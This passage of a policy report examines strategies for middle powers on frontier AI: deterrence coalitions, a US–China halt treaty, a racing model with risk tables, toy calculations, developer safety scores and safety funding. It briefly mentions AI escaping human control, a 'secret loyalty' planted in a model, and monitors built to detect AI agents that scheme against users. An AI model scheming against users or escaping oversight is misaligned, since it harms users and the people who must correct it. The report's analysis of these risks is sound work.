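The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal self-published online in 2026, also relies on states that are not leading the race. It calls for France, the United Kingdom and the EU, or any others that are willing, to act first. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing capacity into a few secure sites, where development of advanced AI would continue under supervision. A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch the computers off. The sites would be far from cities so that, as a last resort, a capable state could destroy one with missiles and kill few people.

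The proposal extends an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarises their argument as predicting that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will use cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres and power supplies to stop that rival. The multi-sovereign version would give many states the ability to carry out such attacks and an institution through which to use it.

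France and Britain matter to the plan because they have nuclear weapons. Under the plan, European states would compare strategies for the transition and start a small coalition, perhaps with only Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. They would then make their nuclear forces harder to disable, build agreement that racing alone threatens everyone, and announce in advance how they might respond to it. France might add land-based missiles, for example. Conjecture and ControlAI want exact red lines, whereas the plan's are deliberately vague so that a government can respond to circumstances, or back down, without losing face. However, a developer could more easily believe that it hasn't crossed a vague line.

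MIRI's November 2025 draft would begin with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council that could act only by consensus. Each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. Other countries with power or leverage over AI could join the council later. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a track record of making AI reliably do what people intend.

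| | Prevention coalition | Multi-sovereign deterrence | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover | Middle powers with 20% of world GDP and population | France, the UK, the EU or other willing states | The United States and China |
| Frontier development | Stops | Continues in shared, supervised sites | Stops |
| Pressure on outsiders | Fixed steps from trade controls to isolation | Vague thresholds; steps from market restrictions to sabotage | Export controls, sanctions and visa bans |
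| Last resort | Self-defence | Missile strikes on data centres | Narrow cyber and military operations |

Scher and colleagues chose the United States and China as first movers because their governments control most frontier development. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Middle powers would therefore still matter, mainly as countries that must be kept from catching up. They would be safer from superintelligence but would at first have no vote on the council, which is a poor result for anyone who wants their voters to share control of AI.

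MIRI's version also includes threats. MIRI's *Summary* says the draft permits states to act against facilities that are developing superintelligence if other methods fail. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, an earlier version of that provision, states would first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. Two superpowers that had stopped their own projects could threaten a smaller state far more credibly than a group of smaller states could threaten either of them.

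### Members might defect

The United States could use separate offers and threats to get members to leave one by one, as it could with a joint frontier project. Leicht calls the Conjecture and ControlAI plan an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that gives every member a large reward for leaving. He respects the paper for being honest about what stopping foreign development would require, but sees that requirement as a reason to abandon the goal.

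Alex Amadori, who speaks for the plan online, called the danger of separate American offers a good point and said the first version did not address it for lack of time. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving the coalition. He also thinks a government would be hard to bribe if it expects that even the best outcome of superintelligence would end its country's independence.

Heavy penalties for leaving would also make governments hesitate to join. The problem is worse in a democracy, where the opposition may win the next election and hold a different view of the danger. MIRI's draft includes a procedure for orderly withdrawal. Amadori's second reply is stronger, but it means that shared fear would hold the coalition together more than the treaty's incentives would, so governments would have to be convinced of the danger before they joined.

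Another worry is that countries outside a coalition could continue developing AI. MIRI replies that a halt can work even if some countries don't join, as long as those that do control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Middle powers have few of the large cloud providers, so this reply supports MIRI's plan more than what Conjecture and ControlAI propose.

### Threats might fail or start a war

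The team's earlier paper gives two reasons to doubt the coalition's threats. It predicts that superpowers will replace foreign chip suppliers within "a handful of years", after which the trade measures would lose much of their force. It also describes nuclear red lines against AI development as "both hazy and terminal". Nobody can say exactly which experiment crosses them, and a nuclear threat can't be carried out in smaller steps.

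The treaty deals with the second fault by adding many steps short of force. It does less about the first, because members would still have to agree on what was happening inside an American or Chinese laboratory. MIRI's draft usefully presumes that anyone who exceeds the compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Members would not have to prove intent, but they would still have to detect the violation.

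Amadori accepts that American or Chinese leaders would bear enormous economic costs to get superintelligence first if they thought it was two to five years away, which is why the plan includes a right of self-defence. He hopes that harsh economic measures could at least slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to strengthen their military deterrence. On this view, the sanctions are mainly a way to delay the superpowers, and the plan depends more on military power than its list of trade measures suggests.

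A pre-emptive attack on the leading AI programme is one of the disasters the treaty is meant to prevent, and the third outcome in the team's own model, yet the treaty would give its members grounds to launch one. Conjecture and ControlAI reply that published red lines and predictable penalties make a surprise less likely. Predictability does reduce the chance of war by misunderstanding, but it doesn't help if a superpower understands the threat and decides to attack first, or hides its research where missiles can't reach it.

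The multi-sovereign proposal argues that even a missile strike on a data centre need not lead to nuclear retaliation, citing Ukraine's strikes inside Russia, which have not provoked it. But Ukraine and Russia were already at war, whereas a French strike on a data centre in Texas would start one. The proposal predicts that France would not take such action until AI is doing much of AI research, and it leaves open whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

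### States might prefer their own weapons

A government that fears American domination more than runaway AI could build or enlarge a nuclear arsenal instead of joining a coalition. Weapons might cost less than AI infrastructure, and the government would not have to trust its partners or accept inspectors in its data centres. Existing arsenals are already a source of leverage in Forethought's plan.

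Nuclear weapons would deter invasion, but they would not protect anyone from an AI that nobody controlled. They might not deter invasion for long either. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that even AI short of superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. Under the multi-sovereign proposal's more optimistic forecast, the United States would need more than three to five years after reaching human-level AI to gain a decisive military advantage. If that is right, France and Britain have some time and need a coalition less. Japan, South Korea and Canada have no nuclear weapons and would have to break or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty to get them.

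### Governments might not accept the risk estimate

All of these measures are extreme if superintelligence is unlikely or manageable. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents to that question gave a lower figure, and there are no past cases of superintelligence against which to check any of these estimates.

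Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% risk is far more than governments accept from nuclear power stations. They are right that a danger can justify action long before it is certain. A finance minister would still ask what the action costs and how much it reduces the risk. A coalition that gave up American AI but failed to stop American development would bear the losses and still face the danger.

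Conjecture and ControlAI also give middle powers a reason to join that doesn't depend on believing AI could cause human extinction. They argue that permanent American or Chinese dominance, or a war to prevent it, would also be disastrous for a middle power. This argument may persuade more ministers, but it also makes the coalition less stable. A country that joined only to protect its sovereignty might leave if Washington credibly guaranteed it, while one that feared extinction would have no reason to accept the offer.

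### Whether any government has adopted the position

No government is publicly known to have endorsed the prevention coalition or offered to found it. The nearest official text is the Call for Control, which does not propose a halt. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was scientific consensus that it would be safe, but the statement does not bind any state. Scher and colleagues acknowledge there is no political will for their own treaty either, and propose starting with measures that build confidence and transparency between states.

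Leicht calls the coalition an "impossible sell" and expects it to offend both middle-power governments and Americans, for much the same reasons that foreign regulation of American developers would. He thinks trying to halt AI development would be economically suicidal, but expects that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain might try it if the next few years go badly enough for them.

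## Whether more democratic developers make the transition safer

Leicht argues that a joint frontier model would protect the countries that paid for it, while Conjecture and ControlAI see any developer that gets close to superintelligence as a danger to every country. Neither argument settles whether the world would be safer if another democracy could build frontier AI. That depends on what the new developer would change, and people who argue about "more developers" often have different changes in mind.

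### Four ways to have more democratic developers

Middle powers could add a developer at the frontier, add one slightly behind it, replace an existing developer, or share control of a single project with the governments that already have a developer.

| Change | Example | Competitors at the frontier | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding at the frontier | A joint middle-power project catches up with OpenAI and Anthropic | One more | The project's members |
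| Adding slightly behind | A European developer trails the leaders by six months | No change at first | One country or bloc, over a weaker model |
| Replacing | A Canadian company takes the place of an American one that drops out | No change | Canada, at the expense of the United States |
| Sharing control | The United States and its allies run one project together | Fewer, if existing developers merge into it | Every member, over the same model |

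Leicht's moonshot would add a competitor to the race, even though its members would share control of one company, because the American and Chinese developers would carry on as before. Only a project that existing developers joined would reduce the number of competitors.

Replacing a developer in one country with a developer in another is the best test of whether a developer's home country matters, since the number of competitors stays the same. This is hard to arrange because a government can found a company but can't make a foreign one stop competing.

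### What another democracy could contribute

Davidson ends the bargaining plan he wrote for Forethought by listing reasons to want stronger middle powers and reasons to fear them. He tries to be impartial but admits that living in Britain biases him.

His first reason is that the world would not depend on one country. If the United States dominated everyone and its political system then failed, the failure would be global. He also thinks that many middle-power democracies look more robust than the American one. They would have an interest in keeping the United States a free-market democracy, because they would want several companies competing to sell them AI and would expect a democratic America to be a more reliable ally.

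Davidson adds that more independent countries could try out different political and legal systems for a world with advanced AI, and could press the United States and China to slow reckless development. He also expects bargaining among many parties to improve the result. For example, a state that wants a share of space resources has to justify its claim by principles others can accept, so agreements tend to reflect the parties' better values.

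Most of these benefits don't require a middle power to train a frontier model. Canada can press Washington for a pause, or try a new way of regulating AI, while using imported models. Davidson doesn't recommend that middle powers develop frontier AI, because catching up with the United States seems very hard. The benefits he lists are reasons to keep middle powers strong, and they support developing frontier AI only if that is a good way to do so.

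One argument for having a developer in a middle-power democracy is that Washington would have less control over it. Washington could not order a company in Paris or Toronto to cut off foreign users, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026, though it could restrict the company's access to chips. If an American president ordered developers to help with something unlawful, a foreign developer would answer to different courts and a different parliament, and its customers would still have a capable model.

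Another developer might also try different safety methods. Most frontier developers train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in the shared method could affect all of them. LawZero's plan for an AI without goals of its own is one real alternative. But a joint project like Leicht's, which would start with American engineers and coding agents, would probably keep many of the existing methods.

### How another developer could make things worse

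The dangers on Davidson's list come from having several powerful actors. War becomes more likely, and competition may drive these actors to build dangerous technology quickly or to hand power to AI that doesn't share human aims. Some weapons, perhaps including engineered diseases, also favour the attacker and become harder to contain as more people can make them. Davidson adds that his own plan carries a danger, because governments that become aware of superintelligence may speed up its arrival.

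More developers also give thieves more places to steal model weights from. Thieves can choose the developer with the weakest security, which might well be a new company that hired thousands of people in several countries within a year or two. A project slightly behind the frontier would be less tempting, but a thief could still do a lot of damage with last year's best model. If that project published its weights, anyone could download them.

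More developers also make it harder to agree to slow down. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has experts grade AI companies. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

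Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that the companies' proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical and verifiable terms, and nobody has promised to stop first. Under those conditions, each new frontier developer adds a company that has to agree and a set of data centres to inspect. Going from three developers to eight would also raise the number of pairs that must trust each other from three to 28.

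A middle-power government could offer to be the first to stop. It would find this easier before it had a developer, because a cabinet that had spent most of $500 billion on catching up would be reluctant to stop just as the project succeeded.

### One Western project or several

Many of the same questions have come up in a debate about American policy. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines proposals to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence into a single project and compares the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power.

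A single project would have no Western competitors to race against. The safety gain might be small, because teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Companies examine their competitors' systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

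It is less clear how a single project with all the West's computing power would affect the race with China. The project might gain a bigger lead, which would let it slow down later, when the most dangerous systems arrived. But China might respond by merging its own efforts, and a large project might lose time to bureaucracy. Pausing would also be politically awkward for a project founded to beat China.

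A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would also attract more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew much larger than the separate companies combined, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than they did.

Concentration of power is the deciding issue for Forethought. With only one project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose abuses, and someone could more easily give the AI a "secret loyalty" to a person or faction. The project would also work more closely with the US government and have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but it calls this very uncertain. It also puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) below 10%, which is lower than many other estimates.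 Readers with a much higher estimate could accept most of the analysis and still prefer one project.

This conclusion doesn't directly carry over to middle powers. Forethought compares one project with several, and several already exist, so its argument does not show that six developers are better than five. Its concern about power is still relevant to where a sixth should be based. All the American developers answer to the same president, and another American company would do little to change that. A Japanese or European developer would put some frontier AI under a different government.

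In early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. The refusal showed that a private developer can resist its government. But xAI, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, is willing to supply the military "without ideological constraints". A government that can choose among several domestic suppliers needs only one to agree, so extra developers limit its power only if it can't switch to another when one refuses.

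Forethought also suggests ways to limit a leading developer without paying the full cost of creating another. Governments could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also require it to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (raw computation adjusted for better methods) of its strongest model. If foreign companies could buy those weights, middle powers would get a follower for much less than the price of a moonshot. But only the US government could impose such a rule on American companies, and it would have to allow the weights to be exported.

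Shared control is a compromise in which several governments run a single project. It reduces the number of competitors and prevents any one government from controlling the result. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how such a project could work, though it describes most of its papers as work in progress. Shared control answers more of the objections than any of the other three changes, but it is also the change that middle powers are least able to bring about.

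### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard mathematical form of the claim that more competitors mean more danger. It models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

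A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Teams don't care who wins when *e* = 0, and consider a competitor's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. The maximum capability, *µ*, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

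Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The easiest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose that all teams choose the same *s*, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of another team is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

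*s* = *µ*/(*en*), which makes the risk of disaster 1 − *µ*/(*en*).

If the importance of skill (*µ*) is at least as large as enmity times the number of teams (*en*), no team benefits from cutting corners and the risk is zero. Otherwise, risk rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

Take *µ* = 2 and maximum enmity. Three teams each choose *s* = 2/3, so the risk of disaster is one in three. If a fourth team joins, everyone lowers *s* to 1/2 and the risk rises to one in two. The formula gives these results for other cases with *µ* = 2:

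| Number of teams | Risk at *e* = 1 | Risk at *e* = 0.75 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 47% | 20% |

These figures show how the effects compare, but they are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real developers. With a fourth team, the risk stays at 33% only if enmity falls from 1 to 0.75. In the model, *e* describes how every team feels about every other. A Canadian developer's arrival gives American and Chinese companies no reason to fear each other less, even if, as supporters of a democratic developer might expect, American companies would mind its success less than a Chinese company's.

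Replacing one team with a similar one does not affect safety unless it also changes the enmity between teams. Sharing control helps more because a merger reduces the number of teams, *n*, and governments that own a project together have less reason to resent its success. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and suggest that joint projects and shared technology could also reduce enmity.

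### What developers know about each other

In the model, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With three teams, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk is 33% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to 50% if each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team then knows it can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capabilities are public, the risk is about 53%.

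This result is awkward for governments that want institutes to publish evaluations of frontier models, because such reports tell each developer how close its competitors are. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also prevent the trust that teams need to reach any agreement. The result also concerns only information about capability. The model has no customers or regulators who could reward a developer for showing that its AI is safe, and such rewards are much of the reason for public testing.

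The version of the model with public information is the most useful for analyzing a developer slightly behind the frontier. In this version, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level *s* is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead, it chooses *s* = 0.6 and the risk is 40%. A newcomer that enters 0.3 behind the leader becomes the new second team and raises the risk to 70%, while one that enters 0.8 behind has no effect. On this account, a company like Mistral does little harm to the leaders' safety while it remains well behind, but a joint project that nearly caught up with them would be dangerous.

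More teams mean more risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk then falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

The model's pessimistic result depends on several assumptions. One is that the first powerful AI settles everything, so the losing teams gain nothing except any comfort they take in who won. If several developers could go on selling similar AI systems, as they do now, they would have less reason to gamble. Another is that precautions always slow development, although a more reliable system is often easier to sell. A third is that the teams start out alike, whereas a middle-power newcomer would have fewer chips and less experience.

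Another assumption, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, makes the model too optimistic. A careless developer in fifth place could still release an AI that helps a terrorist make a pathogen.

### Two toy calculations

That last danger requires a different calculation. The probabilities below are invented and only illustrate how the answer depends on which danger one fears.

**Toy calculation 1. One reckless actor is enough to cause a catastrophe.** Suppose each of *n* developers has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^*n*, which is 14% with three developers and 34% with eight.

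**Toy calculation 2: every safeguard has to fail.** Suppose a permanent worldwide tyranny is possible only if three states all fall to it, and each independently has a 20% chance of falling. The chance that all three fall is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If there were only one state, the chance would be 20%.

Each additional developer adds another chance of an accident, such as a leaked pathogen or an AI escaping human control, but also makes it harder for one dominant government to abuse its power. People who fear accidents therefore tend to want few developers, while those who fear tyranny tend to want several governments to have the technology. The two groups could agree on every probability and still disagree about a joint project because they give different weight to these harms.

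In these calculations, the risk of an accident depends on the number of developers, and the risk of tyranny depends on the number of independent states that have them. A new American company would therefore raise the first risk without lowering the second, while a new European one would raise the first and lower the second. A fourth developer adds about four percentage points to the risk of an accident. A second independent state reduces the risk of tyranny from 20% to 4%, a third reduces it to 0.8%, and a fourth removes only about 0.6 points more. The United States is now the only democracy with frontier developers, so on these numbers, if both disasters were equally bad, the first democratic alternative would be worth its added risk, but separate frontier developers in Canada, France, Japan and Korea would not be.

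That conclusion depends on these states' independence, which is only partial. They buy the same chips, use the same models and read much of the same online media. Suppose each state's overall chance of failure stays at 20%, but there is a 5% chance of a single event that would make all three fail, such as a hidden flaw in an AI that all three governments use. The chance of total failure rises from 0.8% to 5.4%. If the three always fail together, the chance is 20%, and the second and third states add no protection.

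Shared causes, however, lower the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe. If each of eight developers still has a 5% chance of causing one, but two percentage points of that come from a flaw they all share, the chance falls from 34% to 24%. Different safety methods therefore make it less likely that everyone fails but more likely that someone does. Variety helps when the survivors can repair the damage, but not if the first failure kills everyone.

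Racing breaks the assumption in a worse way, because each new competitor can make the others more careless. If a race among eight developers raised each one's chance of causing a catastrophe from 5% to 7%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 44%.

Time matters to the second calculation as well, because it assumes that the surviving states are strong enough to hold out against one that has failed. A European country whose developer is two years behind might be no better able to resist than one with no developer. Middle powers might therefore have to get close to the frontier to gain the benefit, and the race model suggests that is where they would do the most harm.

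### How middle-power developers behave

All these arguments treat a democratic developer as at least as careful as the ones that exist. The available ratings don't support that. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3:

| Developer | Country | Overall score | Published safety framework |
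|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | No |

Europe has the strictest law on general-purpose models, but Mistral, a leading European developer, ranked last of the nine developers on this measure of safety. It failed in five of the six areas and got a D− for the other, information sharing. The experts criticised its weak results on safety benchmarks and its leaders' habit of playing down, and sometimes dismissing, the risks of frontier AI.

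The exact ranking deserves only limited weight. The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on what companies publish and says it can't always distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. One of its indicators is whether a company answered its survey, which Mistral did not. Another is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which measures opinion more than conduct. The institute also exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so it focuses most on dangers that a smaller developer may consider remote.

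Mistral may also have documents that the panel never saw. As a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice, it may have to give the AI Office a safety framework that is not made public. Unpublished documents would not explain the benchmark results, however.

Mistral signed the commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, under which companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, includes it among the signatories that had not done so. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) also lists Mistral among six companies that did not submit their own transparency report, but this is less telling because Anthropic, which leads the safety index, is also one of the six.

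METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, including other middle-power companies such as Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the Emirates. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve such frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%, so a framework could score better than most of the others and still be weak.

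Cohere's low score is due in large part to the risks it chose to cover. In February, Cohere (2025) published a framework that assesses harms to its business customers and the people they serve. It rates discriminatory output, such as a biased summary of a job applicant's CV, as highly likely. It considers malware and child abuse material unlikely in business use, because employers control what staff do with their software. One of Cohere's principles, as stated in the announcement, is to focus on risks that are "known, measured, or observable". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, by contrast, concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

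Cohere's approach is reasonable for a company that sells software for searching documents and summarising contracts, and its framework includes precautions such as outside security tests before major releases. But the approach would be a poor fit for a frontier developer, because many of the worst harms frontier models could cause have not happened yet, so nobody can observe them.

The framework also shows a conflict between sovereignty and safety. Cohere lets customers run its models on their own servers, where it can't see their data, which is what a government worried about foreign control would want. But Cohere monitors for misuse and cuts off abusive accounts only where it can see how people use a model. Elsewhere, the customer has to do the monitoring. If a ministry ran a sovereign frontier model on its own computers, someone other than the developer would have to watch for misuse,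 and that person might work for the minister who was misusing it.

This evidence covers few companies and mostly measures what they put in writing. It still suggests that replacing an American frontier developer with one from a middle-power democracy would currently risk more than it would gain. Replacing Anthropic at the frontier with Mistral as it is now would sharply lower the average quality of published safety work, while replacing xAI would improve little. American developers' scores range from the top of the table almost to the bottom, so nationality is a poor guide to a developer's conduct.

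A new joint project could operate differently from Mistral and Cohere. Its founding governments could require it to publish a framework, submit every model to public institutes before release, and stop if a model crossed a stated limit. Because it would not depend on investors for its next funding round, it could also keep a promise that the leading American developers have abandoned, to pause without waiting for competitors. Under Leicht's design, though, members would have little control once they had paid, so they would have to put these conditions in the founding agreement.

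## Who funds this work

Training a frontier model would take government money on a scale no foundation could match. Most other work on AI safety and governance in middle-power democracies costs far less, and governments, charities and AI companies pay for much of it through grants of $2 million or less. These funders' interests influence which research gets done, and several of the biggest donors are American or develop AI themselves.

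### Technical safety research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for this research, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to the UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes contribute to the fund, as does CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Other supporters include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and charities such as Schmidt Sciences.

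Researchers anywhere could apply, subject to background checks, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. The first 60 awards went to projects in eight countries. American universities lead two of the three projects that AISI describes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI under control, and a Stanford team is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. A British or Canadian minister who mainly wants safer AI has no reason to object to this, but one who wants to build expertise at home is getting less of it than the headline figure suggests.

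AISI planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. It now says on its website for *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason there.

Some of the people who ran the fund have moved to Resolution, a new, privately funded alignment research group whose founders include AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of its alignment team. Their departure might explain the missing second round, but that is a guess. The American funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant ever according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Of this, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant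 from Coefficient Giving*. The other $108 million is still about three times the size of the Alignment Project.

AISI's earlier grants were smaller. Its Systemic Safety Grants paid for 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and services such as health care and transport, according to *Strengthening AI Resilience*. AISI's *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund for research on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. The fund normally pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, which is easier for a university than for a small charity with no reserves.

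Canada gave CIFAR C$27 million for its own safety research programme in November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. This was probably part of the C$50 million Canada had promised its institute. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which contributes to the Alignment Project, also has two related programmes. One, Safeguarded AI, includes work on mathematical proofs that an AI system will behave as specified. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed funding for both programmes as open in September 2026.

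Frontier developers also pay for some outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic partners. In December 2025 the fund announced 11 new grantees, including Apollo Research in Britain, which is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

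The terms of the main programmes come from their own announcements, including the UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical research and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*:

| Programme | Money | Status | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million; £50,000 to £1 million each | Closed September 2025 | Worldwide |
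| AISI Systemic Safety Grants | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | Closed | Based in the UK; foreign collaborators allowed |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 each | Opened March 2025; no closing date listed | Universities and non-profits in the UK and abroad |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | About $40 million; usually $50,000 to $5 million each | Closed April 2025 | Researchers, university laboratories and non-profits |
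| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Two rounds completed; the rest is for narrow, urgent projects | Independent researchers; grantees include a British company |

### Policy research and advocacy

One fund, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, is dedicated to middle powers. It invited proposals for about $10 million in grants, most between $100,000 and $2 million. Astralis's partner on the fund is Macroscopic Ventures, which Granted AI describes as a Swiss non-profit. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, and Astralis aimed to decide within eight weeks, so the last applicants should hear by mid-December.

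Astralis asked for projects that would help governments recognise what is at stake, gain leverage, use it to make AI safer, or bring the United States and China closer to an agreement. These topics are broad enough to include several of the competing strategies. The fund's six advisers include Bengio and Leicht, who has criticised much of the AI safety movement's work in middle powers. But the fund starts from the belief that AI is more likely to be safe if more democratic countries shape it, so a researcher who wanted to test that belief would be asking Astralis to fund work that questions its own purpose.

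Other funders accept applicants from middle powers but have broader aims. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covered six subjects, including law, company policy and international agreements. It required extra checks for organisations that US law does not recognise as charities, and warned that other countries' rules on foreign money could delay payment. Since the call closed, Coefficient Giving has put more staff time into finding projects itself, which could make it harder for a new think tank in Seoul or Warsaw to get noticed.

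The Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* program paid for public campaigning instead of research. Its grants supported work with trade unions in Germany and Greece, a dialogue on military AI between the United States, China and the EU, and a campaign to make an international halt to AI scaling politically acceptable. According to Granted AI, the institute also gave six grants of $15,000 in 2024 for designs of global institutions to govern AI, including a "CERN for AI".

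The European AI & Society Fund supports groups that work on discrimination, surveillance, children's safety and data centres' electricity use. These groups address harms people already experience, whereas most of the other funders here are more concerned with future catastrophes. The fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that it has awarded €13.6 million in 27 countries since 2020.

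| Programme | Money | Status | Applicants outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astralis Foundation, middle powers | About $10 million | Closed October 2026 | Yes; the subject is middle powers |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first grant | Closed January 2026 | Yes, from any country |
| Future of Life Institute, public engagement | Up to $5 million; $100,000 to $500,000 each | Closed February 2025 | Yes, in English |
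| European AI & Society Fund | €10 million raised in 18 months | Continuing | Yes; supports European public-interest groups |
| Foresight Institute, coordination and accountability | Usually $30,000 to $100,000 each | Closed October 2026 | Yes; strong preference for people who will work in person at its hubs |

The Foresight Institute has hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, according to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* page. In its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, it invited proposals on how AI agents can check one another, when people should keep control of decisions, and whether insurers could put a price on AI risk. Grantees have to publish their code and data, so the results would also be available to any government.

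The Hewlett Foundation (2026) is larger than any of these funders except Coefficient Giving. In July it announced $100 million over five years for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, including help for allied governments to develop rules "while advancing American leadership". A Canadian institute could easily accept this money to study incident reporting, but might feel less comfortable applying for it to study how Canada could depend less on American models. Some new American programmes exclude foreign applicants. In September, Humanity AI (2026) announced a $10 million call open only to non-profits based in the United States.

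Founders Pledge chose its own projects. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants, worth about $1.16 million in total:

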